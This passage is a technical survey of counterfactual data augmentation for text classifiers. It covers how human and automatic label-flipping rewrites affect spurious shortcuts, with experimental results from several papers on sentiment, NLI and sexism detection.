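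A positive example has robust features centred on μ_r. After the shift they are centred on −μ_r and the label is −1, so the centre is still the label times μ_r. The spurious features remain centred on μ_s, although the label has changed. In the combined data, half of the examples with each label have spurious features centred on μ_s and half have them centred on −μ_s. These cancel, and the best least-squares predictor has the weights

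ŵ_c = [Σ_r⁻¹ μ_r, 0],

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the robust features. This is the predictor one wants.

Now suppose the editors change only some of the robust features, with mean μ_r1, and leave the others, with mean μ_r2. The unedited ones stay put while the label flips, exactly as the spurious features do, so they lose their weight too:

ŵ_inc = [Σ_r1⁻¹ μ_r1, 0, 0].

This predictor has lost the shortcut along with part of the evidence. To find out whether that is a good trade, Joshi and He consider test data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. They give every feature a variance of 1 around its centre and set the lengths of μ_r and μ_s to 1. Let a be the squared length of μ_r1, which is the edited share of the robust evidence. The error is the average squared difference between a predictor's output and that of the robust predictor. It is 1/6 without any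 rewrites, and with partial edits it is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The second error is larger when a is below 1/2, so in this model the rewrites do harm if they cover less than half of the evidence.

Joshi and He's paper gives the threshold as 0.767 because a step in its appendix leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features. These features are correlated since both follow the label, and restoring the missing term gives 1/2. The correction doesn't affect the paper's qualitative conclusion. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, derive the same problem, which they call myopia, from Fisher's linear discriminant, a method that finds the direction that best separates two classes. Under Joshi and He's assumptions, the 2023 paper's formula also gives a threshold of 1/2.

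The table shows the error for several values of a, and the accuracy under the same assumptions if the sign of the output decides the label.

| Training data | Edited share a | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | none | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Originals and rewrites | 0.2 | 0.333 | 67.3% |
| Originals and rewrites | 0.5 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Originals and rewrites | 0.8 | 0.056 | 81.4% |
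| Originals and rewrites | 1 | 0 | 84.1% |

The threshold depends on how the shortcut changes in the test data. If the spurious features predicted the wrong label there as strongly as they predicted the right one in training, the predictor trained on originals would do no better than guessing, and even a small edited share would be an improvement. Partial edits therefore help more against a shortcut that reverses than against one that stops predicting the label.

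The problem also arises with losses other than least squares. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. Training pushes the output up for a positive text and down for its negative rewrite. Extra weight on the edited features does both at once, whereas extra weight on a shared feature moves both outputs in the same direction, so a better fit on one text is offset by a worse fit on the other.

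### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He sorted the human rewrites of SNLI by type of edit to see whether real classifiers behave this way. The editors had replaced a word with another of the same type ("swimming" with "running"), replaced a short phrase ("saw" with "had just met"), inserted or deleted words, or changed a number word or a negation. Edits to number words and negations made up only about 8% of the sorted examples, so the editors had rarely changed two important kinds of evidence.

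They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 rewrites of one kind, then tested it on each kind separately. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number word | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
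| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A classifier trained on insertions did well on insertions, but on replaced words it scored more than seven points below one trained without any rewrites. Training on replaced phrases transferred better to other kinds of rewrites, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the same changes.

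Part of this pattern depends on which examples went into the training sets. When Joshi and He repeated the test with five different samples, training on replaced words matched or beat training on unedited pairs for all six kinds of edit, so the harm in the table's second row may have come from the particular sample used. Training on insertions still did worse than training on unedited pairs for four of the other five kinds. The gap was largest for negation, at nine points, though that test set has only 80 examples.

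The harm also disappeared in larger training sets. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them rewrites, a classifier trained on insertions scored 80.4% on replaced words, compared with 79.9% for one trained only on unedited data. Joshi and He suggest that the many ordinary examples keep the classifier from relying too heavily on one kind of edit.

They found mixed results on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Each training set had 9,427 questions, of which 683 were rewrites of one kind. Training on rewrites with replaced words raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.8% on rewrites with changed number words, but training on rewrites with changed negations lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 63.2% on those with replaced words. Editing one kind of evidence can thus help with another, so the linear model, in which unedited evidence always loses its weight, is too pessimistic about pretrained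 networks.

### Rewrites compared with ordinary examples

An editor could spend the time a rewrite takes on writing a new example, so rewrites should be compared with the same number of unedited examples. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 8,300 originals and rewrites from Kaushik and colleagues, 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They tested each model on MNLI, which draws on more varied sources than SNLI.

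Adding the rewrites to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but adding the same number of unedited pairs improved it just as much. One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original text, so each rewrite exposes the classifier to less new language than a new pair would. The set with rewrites contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, while the unedited set of the same size contained 60,200.

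Joshi and He also varied the amount of training data and found that on MNLI, the rewrites helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more examples, unedited data worked as well and then better, which suggests that the additional rewrites mostly repeated the same kinds of edit. With the full set of rewrites, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, compared with 59.7% for unedited data, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the rewrites and 73.8% without them. Joshi and He attribute this to RoBERTa's better pretraining, which already lets it learn from rare examples in ordinary data, so it has less to gain from rewrites.

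RoBERTa's loss of almost four points may be an overestimate. When Qiu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, with training sets of equal size, RoBERTa scored 70.4% on one half of MNLI's test data with or without the rewrites. On the other half, it scored 70.8% with them and 71.3% without. Huang, Liu and Bowman found no clear difference either. None of the three studies found that the rewrites improve RoBERTa's performance on MNLI, and only one found a substantial disadvantage.

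The rewrites have a better chance of working in sentiment classification. Fan and colleagues argue that simpler tasks have fewer robust features, so editors are more likely to change most of them. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, training on the rewritten film reviews slightly raised average accuracy on four outside datasets, from 85.4% to 86.3% for BERT and from 87.1% to 87.7% for RoBERTa.

### What a rewrite costs

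If edits cost less than new examples, a developer can buy more questions with the same budget. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, paid $0.20 for each edited BoolQ question and guessed that writing a new one would cost about $0.60. If a new question costs one unit and an edit costs r units, a group of one original and three edits costs 1 + 3r. At r = 1/3, the ratio of those two prices, a group costs two units, so a budget of 1,500 units buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions, compared with 1,500 if all were new. At r = 0.6 it buys about 2,140, and at r = 1 there is no saving.

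With this budget, Khashabi and colleagues found that buying edited questions worked better than buying new ones when r, the cost of an edit relative to a new question, was 0.6 or less. At their estimated ratio of 1/3, they reported an advantage of about 10% on questions edited by experts and 5% on MultiRC, a reading test from another source. When edits cost as much as new questions, the two worked about equally well.

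Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) found in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* that editing existing sentences did not save annotators time. They had professional annotators write three hypotheses per premise, one for each label. Some annotators started with empty text boxes, while others edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Both groups took three to four minutes per premise. Huang, Liu and Bowman relied on this result when they concluded that rewrites collected in the usual way had no obvious value as training data.

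The disagreement arises partly because the tasks differ. Bowman and colleagues didn't ask anyone to flip the label of a finished example, and a one-sentence hypothesis is quick to write from scratch. A new question about a passage may take longer, though the $0.60 figure is a guess. The price of an edit also varies widely, since Kaushik and colleagues had paid $0.65 per revision. Developers would have to measure both costs for their own task.

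The evidence on questions is inconsistent even when models train on about the same number of examples. RoBERTa answered 76.5% of MultiRC questions correctly after training on Khashabi and colleagues' full edited collection, and 70.3% after training on a similar number of original BoolQ questions. But the test has only 260 questions, so the gap is about 16 questions. Joshi and He used the same edits and also tested on MultiRC questions. They found that with roughly 1,000 training examples, rewrites did about as well as unedited data, but they did worse than unedited data as the training set grew.

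### Shortcuts that editors create or strengthen

Flipping labels does not prevent the words that editors insert from becoming new shortcuts. Suppose "not" appears in 30 of 100 positive film reviews and 30 of 100 negative ones. Editors make each positive review negative by inserting "not", and each negative review positive by changing an adjective. Among the originals and rewrites together, "not" appears in 130 negative texts and 60 positive ones. The share of texts containing "not" that are negative has risen from 50% to 68%.

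Joshi and He found a similar effect in the SNLI rewrites. Most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions, and the rewrites increased that share. To see whether this affected RoBERTa, they used a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited pairs and 49.6% after training on the rewrites. On ordinary MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis and a label other than contradiction, the accuracies were 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

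This result has held up better than the one on MNLI as a whole. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the rewrites lowered accuracy on the negation test from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT and from 52.5% to 45.8% for RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse on this test when trained with the rewrites than with the 1,700 originals alone, so adding rewrites to existing data can make a classifier less reliable.

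The rewrites also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Among pairs whose premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis words, Joshi and He found a higher share of entailments after rewriting. It is less clear that this did any harm. On a challenge set built to defeat the overlap rule, classifiers scored below 10% with or without the rewrites. On the word-overlap part of the stress tests, Qiu and colleagues found that the rewrites raised accuracy by about four points for BERT and three for RoBERTa, though scores varied considerably between runs.

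Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, describe a more serious case. Editors can often make a sexist post harmless by changing a gendered word. A classifier trained on these rewrites learns to treat gendered words as signs of sexism, although many harmless posts contain them, including reports by people who have suffered sexism. When Sen and colleagues tested BERT on posts from another source that contained gendered words, it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones after ordinary training and 37% after training on rewrites.

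It also missed far fewer sexist posts, 33% instead of 64%, so some of the false alarms may come from its being more likely to flag any post. But on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, training on rewrites cut BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8%, partly because BERT learned to accept friendly statements about minorities.

Editing can also weaken the negation shortcut. When Bowman and colleagues had annotators write hypotheses by editing a copy of the premise, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. RoBERTa's accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 57.9% to 40.4%, not far above guessing. But a dataset with fewer shortcuts does not always produce a better classifier. As preliminary training for eight other language tasks, the edited data gave RoBERTa an average score of 69.6, compared with 72.2 for hypotheses written from scratch.

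### Would more varied edits help?

Defenders of label flipping can reply that these failures come from repetitive editing, which better instructions could correct. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Joshi and He, who kept the training set at 700 originals and 700 rewrites and started with insertions only. As they replaced some of the insertions with other kinds of edit, adding one kind at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose. With all the kinds included, the rewrites gave higher accuracy than the same number of unedited pairs. The improvement must come from the set's composition, since its size never changed.

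Sen and colleagues found a similar benefit on HateCheck. Models trained on a mixture of edits to identity words and more general edits, such as inserted negations, wrongly flagged fewer texts as hate speech than models trained only on identity-word edits, and performed no worse overall.

Qiu and colleagues trained T5, another pretrained network, on SNLI originals plus one to four rewrites of each. Two of the four rewrites change the premise and two change the hypothesis. Average accuracy on five outside tests rose from 58.6% with one rewrite to 64.5% with four, while training on 20,000 unedited pairs gave 61.2%. However, the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so the variety of rewrites isn't the only possible cause. Most of the advantage over the unedited pairs comes from the word-overlap test, where accuracy was 67.1% with four rewrites and 52.9% with the unedited pairs.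 On the other four tests, the gain was 1.5 points or less.

A developer can also change the training procedure. Qiu and colleagues process each original together with its rewrite and add a contrastive loss, which makes the network's representations more similar for texts with the same label and less similar for texts with different labels. The network then has to distinguish a text not only from its own rewrite but also from many unrelated texts, which differ from it in far more than the edited words. This raised RoBERTa's average on the five outside NLI tests from 63.8% to 66.8%. Unedited data gave 64.7% with ordinary training, and 65.9% with a contrastive loss and machine-made paraphrases, so the rewrites contributed only about a point. Fan and colleagues report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% from two other constraints on training.

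All of these experiments used networks from 2018 to 2020, and Qiu and colleagues call theirs relatively old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tests across kinds of edit with models from 2025 or 2026. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's rewrites in several languages and found that the classifiers generally became more robust on SIB200, a topic classification dataset. But it tested robustness on human-written rewrites, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers would handle evidence that the training rewrites left unchanged.

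Recent rewriting can still be partial by design. For NLI, Bae and colleagues had a language model turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa, but left out the neutral label. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa suggests that stronger pretraining reduces the benefit of rewrites, and perhaps the harm, but two models are too few to predict how a current one would respond.

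## Generating the rewrites automatically

A program can rewrite far more texts than Kaushik and colleagues' editors could, but it needs something to replace their understanding of what makes a review favourable. Automatic methods generally follow the same steps:

1. Choose the words to change.
2. Write replacements that suit a different label.
3. Check whether the label has really changed, and discard the failures.
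4. Train on the originals and the remaining rewrites together.

Choosing the words and checking the label both require judging what decides the label. The methods below get that judgement from matching sentences in the dataset, a dictionary, a trained classifier or a large language model.

### Matched sentences and antonyms

A negative review of an e-book contains the sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". A logistic regression gives both "boring" and "free" strongly negative weights, the latter because "free" often occurs in negative Kindle reviews. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) adapted their earlier matching method to distinguish the two words.

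For each heavily weighted word, the program searches for a sentence with the opposite label that is almost identical apart from one other heavily weighted word. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" are such a pair, with a similarity of 0.977 when "amazing" and "boring" are removed. If a word's best match scores above 0.95, the program treats the word as genuine evidence. It then looks up an antonym and accepts it only if the classifier gives it a weight of the opposite sign. In a negative sentence containing "boring" and "free", for example, the program replaces "boring" with "interesting", leaves "free" unchanged, and labels the new sentence positive. Training on such rewrites moved the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.92. The shortcut is weaker but remains, partly because the program can't rewrite a review that contains none of the words it treats as genuine evidence.

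The program found 32 words in the film reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. Its weakness is that it needs only one good match to count a word as genuine. If a collection contains "A typical horror film" with a negative label and "A typical romantic film" with a positive one, the program would count "horror" as genuine because the surrounding words are identical.

Wang and Culotta also tried lists of genuine words chosen by people. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on full-length film reviews.

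| Source of the rewrites | Original reviews | Human-rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonyms, words chosen by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonyms, 65 words chosen by people from the classifier's top words | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Antonyms, 282 words chosen by people from the whole vocabulary | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Human editors | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Antonyms from the longest list did almost as well as human editors on the rewritten reviews, but they lowered the score on ordinary reviews by more than four points. A list of about 100 words gave most of the benefit. The people who made the list only had to name words of praise and complaint, not identify shortcuts.

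Replacing words with their antonyms often fails to reverse a review's sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* gives the example of a reviewer who finds it "amazing" that the makers of a feeble adaptation had the guts to call it Wuthering Heights. The antonym method changes "amazing" to "unimpressive" and labels the result positive, but the sentence is still a complaint.

### Letting a classifier choose the words

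*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) generates rewrites without matching or a dictionary. It trains RoBERTa-large on the original data and scores each word by the length of its gradient, the attribution method that Bastings and colleagues recommend for BERT. It then hides the highest-scoring words, and T5, a network trained to fill gaps in text, writes new ones for a chosen label. In one example, the premise that a group of men are riding bicycles in a line entails the hypothesis "The men riding together". AutoCAD changed the hypothesis to "The men riding horses", which contradicts the premise.

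T5 has no finished rewrites to learn from. It practises by restoring the hidden words of original texts, given the correct label. But the surrounding text often gives those words away, so T5 could learn to ignore the label. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for restoring the original words under a wrong label. The total loss is

L = −Σ log P(z_t | rest, y) − α Σ log(1 − P(z_t | rest, ŷ)),

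where z_t are the hidden words, "rest" is the text before them and around the gaps, y is the correct label and ŷ a wrong one. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If T5 gives "boring" a probability of 0.9 in a review that should be positive, the penalty before weighting is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it is only about 0.1. On SNLI, the penalty raised the rate of successful label flips from 42% to 69%.

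The same RoBERTa classifier used to choose what to change then checks the output, and the program keeps a rewrite only if the classifier predicts the intended label.

### Larger edits

*NeuroCounterfactuals* instead chooses the words to keep. A program links phrases in a review to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and finds mostly nouns such as "film" and "source material". GPT-2, an early language model, then writes a new sentence that should contain those phrases. The version used has been adapted to sentences with the opposite sentiment. "Horror" would probably be among the phrases, so the genre would remain even if nobody suspected it was a shortcut. The method still relies on prior knowledge, namely the rule of thumb that nouns name the subject and other words carry the opinion, which fails for nouns like "masterpiece" and "mess".

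Without the required words, the rewrites were less useful on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Rewrites closer to the original also generally helped more than looser ones, so it is worth keeping the edits fairly small.

In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) train a search program on human rewrites. Given a film review, the program searches about 8 million sentences for similar ones with the opposite verdict. For a complaint about an opaque and boring sequel, it finds "The most delightful trailer ever". GPT-3, a large language model, then edits the original review, guided by words from the retrieved sentences. Its prompt contains the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their editors and four worked examples.

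The retrieved words are meant to prevent repetitive edits. On MNLI, GPT-3 made 1,400 of its roughly 9,500 edits by negation without them, compared with 691 with them. Adding the repetitive edits to the training data lowered accuracy on HANS, a challenge set for the word-overlap shortcut, from 68.2% to 64.4%, while adding the edits made with retrieval raised it to 72.6%. When an ordinary keyword search replaced the trained one, accuracy was 60.5%, so much of the improvement depended on the human judgements behind the trained search.

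### Comparisons with human rewrites and ordinary data

The table compares the automatic rewrites with human ones. The *NeuroCounterfactuals* results are for the version that keeps the opening of each sentence, and come from a test where all the training sets were the same size.

| Method and classifier | Test | No rewrites | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, BERT | Average of six NLI tests | 60.4% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
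| Wen and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | Average of six NLI tests | 75.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, RoBERTa | Twitter | 77.9% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, RoBERTa | Amazon | 90.4% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Dixit and colleagues, DeBERTa | SST-2 | 84.6% | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| Dixit and colleagues, DeBERTa | Human-rewritten reviews | 83.8% | 88.5% | 86.4% |

Wen and colleagues' comparison favours the program, which could edit all 20,000 originals, while the human rewrites covered fewer than 2,000. With the larger classifier, even this advantage made almost no difference. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, the automatic rewrites beat human ones on Amazon when the training sets differed in size, but only matched them when the sets were the same size. Human rewrites still do better on test reviews that people rewrote, where the editors' habits may help.

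The comparison with ordinary data is less clear. In the *NeuroCounterfactuals* test, all the training sets had 8,173 examples. Replacing 2,203 originals with rewrites raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Amazon, 0.8 on Twitter and almost nothing on Yelp. When Wang and Culotta cut their enlarged training sets back to the original size, accuracy changed by less than four points, so their gains did not come mainly from having more text.

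For comparison, Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews to the training data, and accuracy on SST-2 fell from 84.6% to 73.2%. More reviews of the same general kind shouldn't lower accuracy so much, so this is a poor baseline for the 90.8% they got from rewrites. Their NLI comparison is more convincing. Training on the rewrites gave results 1.7 points higher on HANS and half a point lower on SNLI than training on the same number of examples from WaNLI, a dataset that people had checked.

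### Why rewrites with wrong labels can still help

Many of these rewrites have the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues checked 100 from each task and found errors in 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the sentence pairs. *NeuroCounterfactuals* reports that only about half of the rewrites in a sample of 50 had changed the sentiment. The earlier example of the 200 film reviews shows how such data can still help.

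Suppose a program keeps all the genre words but fails to reverse the verdict in 40% of the reviews, leaving their text unchanged under the new label. "Horror" still appears in 100 negative and 100 positive texts, because the program flips the label whether or not the rewrite succeeds. The errors do weaken the genuine words. Of the 40 negative reviews with "dull", 16 keep the word and get the label "positive", so "dull" ends up in 50 negative and 26 positive texts, compared with 50 and 10 after perfect rewriting. The shortcut is gone, and "dull" is still a useful sign of a negative review.

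The effect depends on the task. When Bae and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on CORE's rewrites, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 90.1% on SST-2, but fell from 87.5% to 64.7% on ordinary SNLI pairs and by about 11 points on MNLI.

### When the classifier picks its own shortcut

Using a classifier to choose the words is circular. Suppose the classifier relies entirely on genre. In "This horror film is dull", it picks "horror" as the decisive word. The program changes that word to "romantic", the classifier labels the new sentence positive, and "This romantic film is dull" is added to the training set as a positive review. This example teaches the shortcut, whereas the same sentence with its original negative label would have weakened it.

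If the program does this to all 200 reviews, the counts come out as follows.

| Word | Originals (neg. / pos.) | After changing the opinions | After changing the genre words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 80 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 160 / 40 |
| "ghost" | 48 / 12 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| "dull" | 40 / 10 | 50 / 10 | 50 / 50 |

The shortcut is as strong as before, and "dull" no longer predicts anything.

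Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier was also exposed to the spurious features, so they rewrite only texts that it labels correctly, assuming that it is more likely to have used genuine evidence there. But a classifier that uses the genre rule correctly labels only the reviews that fit it. Rewriting only these 160 reviews would leave "horror" in 160 negative and 20 positive texts, raising the word's negative share from 80% to 89%.

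Real classifiers also respond to opinions, so the problem is less severe in practice. Wen and colleagues found that hiding some of the selected words in the training data lowered BERT's accuracy more than hiding other words did, including on the challenge sets. Many of the selected words must therefore have been genuine evidence for the label. The selected words overlapped moderately with those that people had highlighted as reasons for the label (an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

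Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *C2L*, object that choosing words by attribution can pass the classifier's bias on to the new data. In "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the gradient method picked "celebrity". In a favourable sentence about a sexual taboo and "a really funny movie", it picked "taboo". Their remedy is to test each candidate several times:

1. BERT, without any training on the labelled data, suggests four substitutes for the word.
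2. The trained classifier labels the four resulting sentences.
3. If the labels are evenly split between positive and negative, the word counts as genuine. Otherwise, the program tries the next candidate.

This procedure picked "not" and "funny" in the two examples. The program then masks the genuine word in one copy of the text and an irrelevant word in another, rather than writing a new sentence. It trains the classifier so that its representation of the original is closer to that of the second copy than to that of the first.

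BERT's accuracy on human-rewritten film reviews rose from 89.3% to 92.6%, and on rewritten sentence pairs from 52.7% to 54.5%. Testing each word with a single substitute gave at most 92.0% and 53.0%. Searching the training data for matching sentences, as Wang and Culotta did, gave only 91.1% and 50.4%, probably because the training set has fewer than 2,000 texts and so contains few close matches. The differences between the better versions are small compared with the variation between runs.

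Using four substitutes protects against an occasional mistake, but not against a bias in the classifier, which labels all four sentences. Suppose BERT, which supplies substitutes from outside the dataset, replaces "horror" with "slasher", "zombie", "romantic" and "family". If the classifier relies on genre, it may label two of the sentences negative and two positive, so "horror" passes the test.

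The improvement also did not carry over to a stronger network. When Bae and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa-large, average accuracy was about one point lower than with ordinary training on both sentiment and NLI, and five points lower on sexism detection.

### When the generator assumes the likeliest reading

Even a generator that usually interprets text correctly can leave a gap in the data. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show this for label-preserving edits. Their classifier should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and reviewers are equally likely to like or dislike the product.

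| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Given a review with a positive tone, the generator infers that the writer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time. It then rewrites the same content in a negative tone, as if the writer had disliked the product, and keeps the "helpful" label. But the writer could also be a sarcastic person who disliked the product and would have used a neutral tone if they had liked it. The generator doesn't account for this possibility, so it never writes the neutral version. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but it isn't trained to treat a neutral tone the same way.

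Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the likeliest context constrains the classifier at most as much as considering every context, and can constrain it less. This is harmless if the training data already include neutral reviews with the same content, because the generator would then write positive versions of them. In this example, though, only 5% of reviews are neutral. Mouli and colleagues propose sampling several plausible contexts for each text. Their result applies to human editors as well as programs, since both can settle on the obvious reading.

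### Instructing a large language model

A large language model has learned a lot about praise and complaint from other text, so it doesn't need the biased dataset to learn what determines a review's label. It can have its own biases, but there is no particular reason to expect them to include an accidental link between a word and a label found only in one collection of reviews.

Bae and colleagues' method, SALAD, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to generate the rewrites. It still uses a trained classifier, in a smaller role, to identify the relevant parts of speech. The researchers delete all the words of one part of speech from the training texts and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. If the average drop exceeds 0.1, they count that part of speech as relevant. In their illustration, verbs, nouns and adjectives count as relevant, while pronouns, conjunctions, determiners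 and numbers do not.

The prompt gives GPT-4o-mini the original label, the target label, the relevant parts of speech and an instruction to change only a few words. Parts of speech are too coarse to identify a shortcut, since "horror" and "masterpiece" are both nouns, so the model has to choose which words to change. The table shows how GPT-4o-mini and a human editor rewrote the same negative review.

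| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll. |
| Human editor | Long, fascinating, soulful. Never have I been so sad to see ending credits roll. |
| Language model | Short, exciting, delightful. Always have I been so happy to see the beginning credits roll. |

The human editor kept "Long" and "ending", which suit a film that the reviewer didn't want to end. The language model replaced every word that had an obvious opposite, so its review is positive but changes words that could have stayed. In CORE's version, the writer hates the film and is tired of watching it, so the positive label is wrong.

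SALAD also makes a label-preserving copy of each text by masking a few random words from the irrelevant parts of speech, choosing different words in each pass through the data. It then adds a contrastive loss,

L_CL = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α),

where d is the distance between the network's representations, x is the original, x⁺ the masked copy and x⁻ the rewrite. The loss reaches zero once the rewrite is farther from the original than the masked copy is, by at least the margin α. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large.

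| Task and test | Ordinary training | Human rewrites | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 79.4% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Sentiment, tweets | 73.0% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Sentiment, Yelp | 94.9% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Sexism, human-rewritten statements | 49.2% | 91.8% | 88.5% |
| Sexism, separate source | 81.0% | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| NLI, human-rewritten pairs | 69.9% | 71.6% | 80.9% |
| NLI, difficult MNLI pairs | 73.3% | 71.7% | 74.1% |

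The classifier trained on human rewrites did not get the masked copies or the contrastive loss, so these results don't show that the language model writes better examples than people do. Bae and colleagues also trained classifiers on each set of rewrites without either addition. Average accuracy on the outside sentiment tests was 89.6% with the language model's rewrites and 88.9% with human ones. On the outside NLI tests, it was 68.8% with the language model's rewrites and 71.6% with human ones. Training on human rewrites also gave higher accuracy on the test sets closest to the training data, by about two points for sentiment and almost nine for NLI.

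The complete method scored 92.2% and 74.5% on the same outside tests, so much of SALAD's advantage comes from how it trains. The analysis of parts of speech contributes little to these two scores, which fell by less than a point when random edits replaced the masked copies. The same change lowered accuracy by more than five points on NLI tests close to the training data.

SALAD needs no list of shortcut words, but Bae and colleagues still had to make several choices in advance. They wrote the prompt for each task, set the threshold, tuned the contrastive loss weight for each dataset and left the neutral label out of the NLI rewrites.

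### Editing statements and rebuilding the text

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, take a text apart before editing it. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the text into triples of subject, relation and object. "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).
2. Several trained classifiers each report the words most important to their predictions. A word that a majority of them report counts as principal. A word that only a minority report counts as spurious.
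3. The language model changes the triples with principal words to suit a new label and keeps those with spurious words. The program shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few of them and swaps gendered words.
4. The language model writes a new text from the edited triples.

The new text can differ a great deal from the original in wording and order. Jin and colleagues accept this as long as the new text keeps the suspected shortcut words and has a new label, because they want more variety than minimal edits provide.

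They use several classifiers because different networks rely on different words. When they compared the five most important words for each of four networks, all four shared a word in only 14% to 27% of film-review sentences from SST-2, depending on the attribution method, and in under 9% of full IMDb reviews. The types of word also differed, with nouns making up 68% of RoBERTa-large's most important words on SST-2 and 35% of those for BART, another pretrained network. A rewrite based on the words important to one network may therefore do little to remove another's shortcuts.

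A majority vote removes the quirks of individual classifiers, but all of them learn from the same data. If "horror" is as strongly associated with negative reviews as "dreadful", most classifiers may rely on it, and the vote will label it principal. Conversely, if only one classifier uses a genuine sign of disapproval, the method treats it as spurious and preserves it, which leaves the rewrite incomplete. Jin and colleagues let engineers add known shortcut words to the spurious list, and the gender swaps use an existing list from WinoBias, a dataset for testing gender bias.

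Triples also cause a problem when a shortcut and an opinion fall in the same one. "This horror film is dull" gives a single triple, (this horror film, is, dull). Even if the vote correctly identifies "horror" as spurious and "dull" as principal, the stated rule counts any triple with a spurious word as spurious and leaves it unchanged, so the complaint would remain. The method suits longer texts better, where one statement mentions the genre and another gives the verdict.

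Jin and colleagues tested the method on two sentiment datasets and two NLI datasets with BERT, DeBERTa, T5 and ModernBERT. They report that in most cases it outperformed the other augmentation methods, including those that generate label-flipping edits. They attribute this to the greater variety of the rebuilt texts.

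## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

A classifier can score higher on a benchmark after its training data is edited and still use the shortcut. A developer can check for this with five tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort: accuracy on ordinary test data, accuracy on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label, the effect of swapping the shortcut word, accuracy on out-of-distribution data, and a comparison with a classifier trained on the same number of unedited examples.

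The following figures are invented. A developer trains one classifier on the original film reviews and another on edited ones, then tests both on 1,000 unedited reviews with the same mix of genres and verdicts as the original collection.

| Test reviews | Number | Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative horror | 400 | 96% | 90% |
| Positive horror | 100 | 50% | 84% |
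| Negative romantic | 100 | 60% | 82% |
| Positive romantic | 400 | 96% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 87.8% | 88.6% |

### Average accuracy and accuracy against the shortcut

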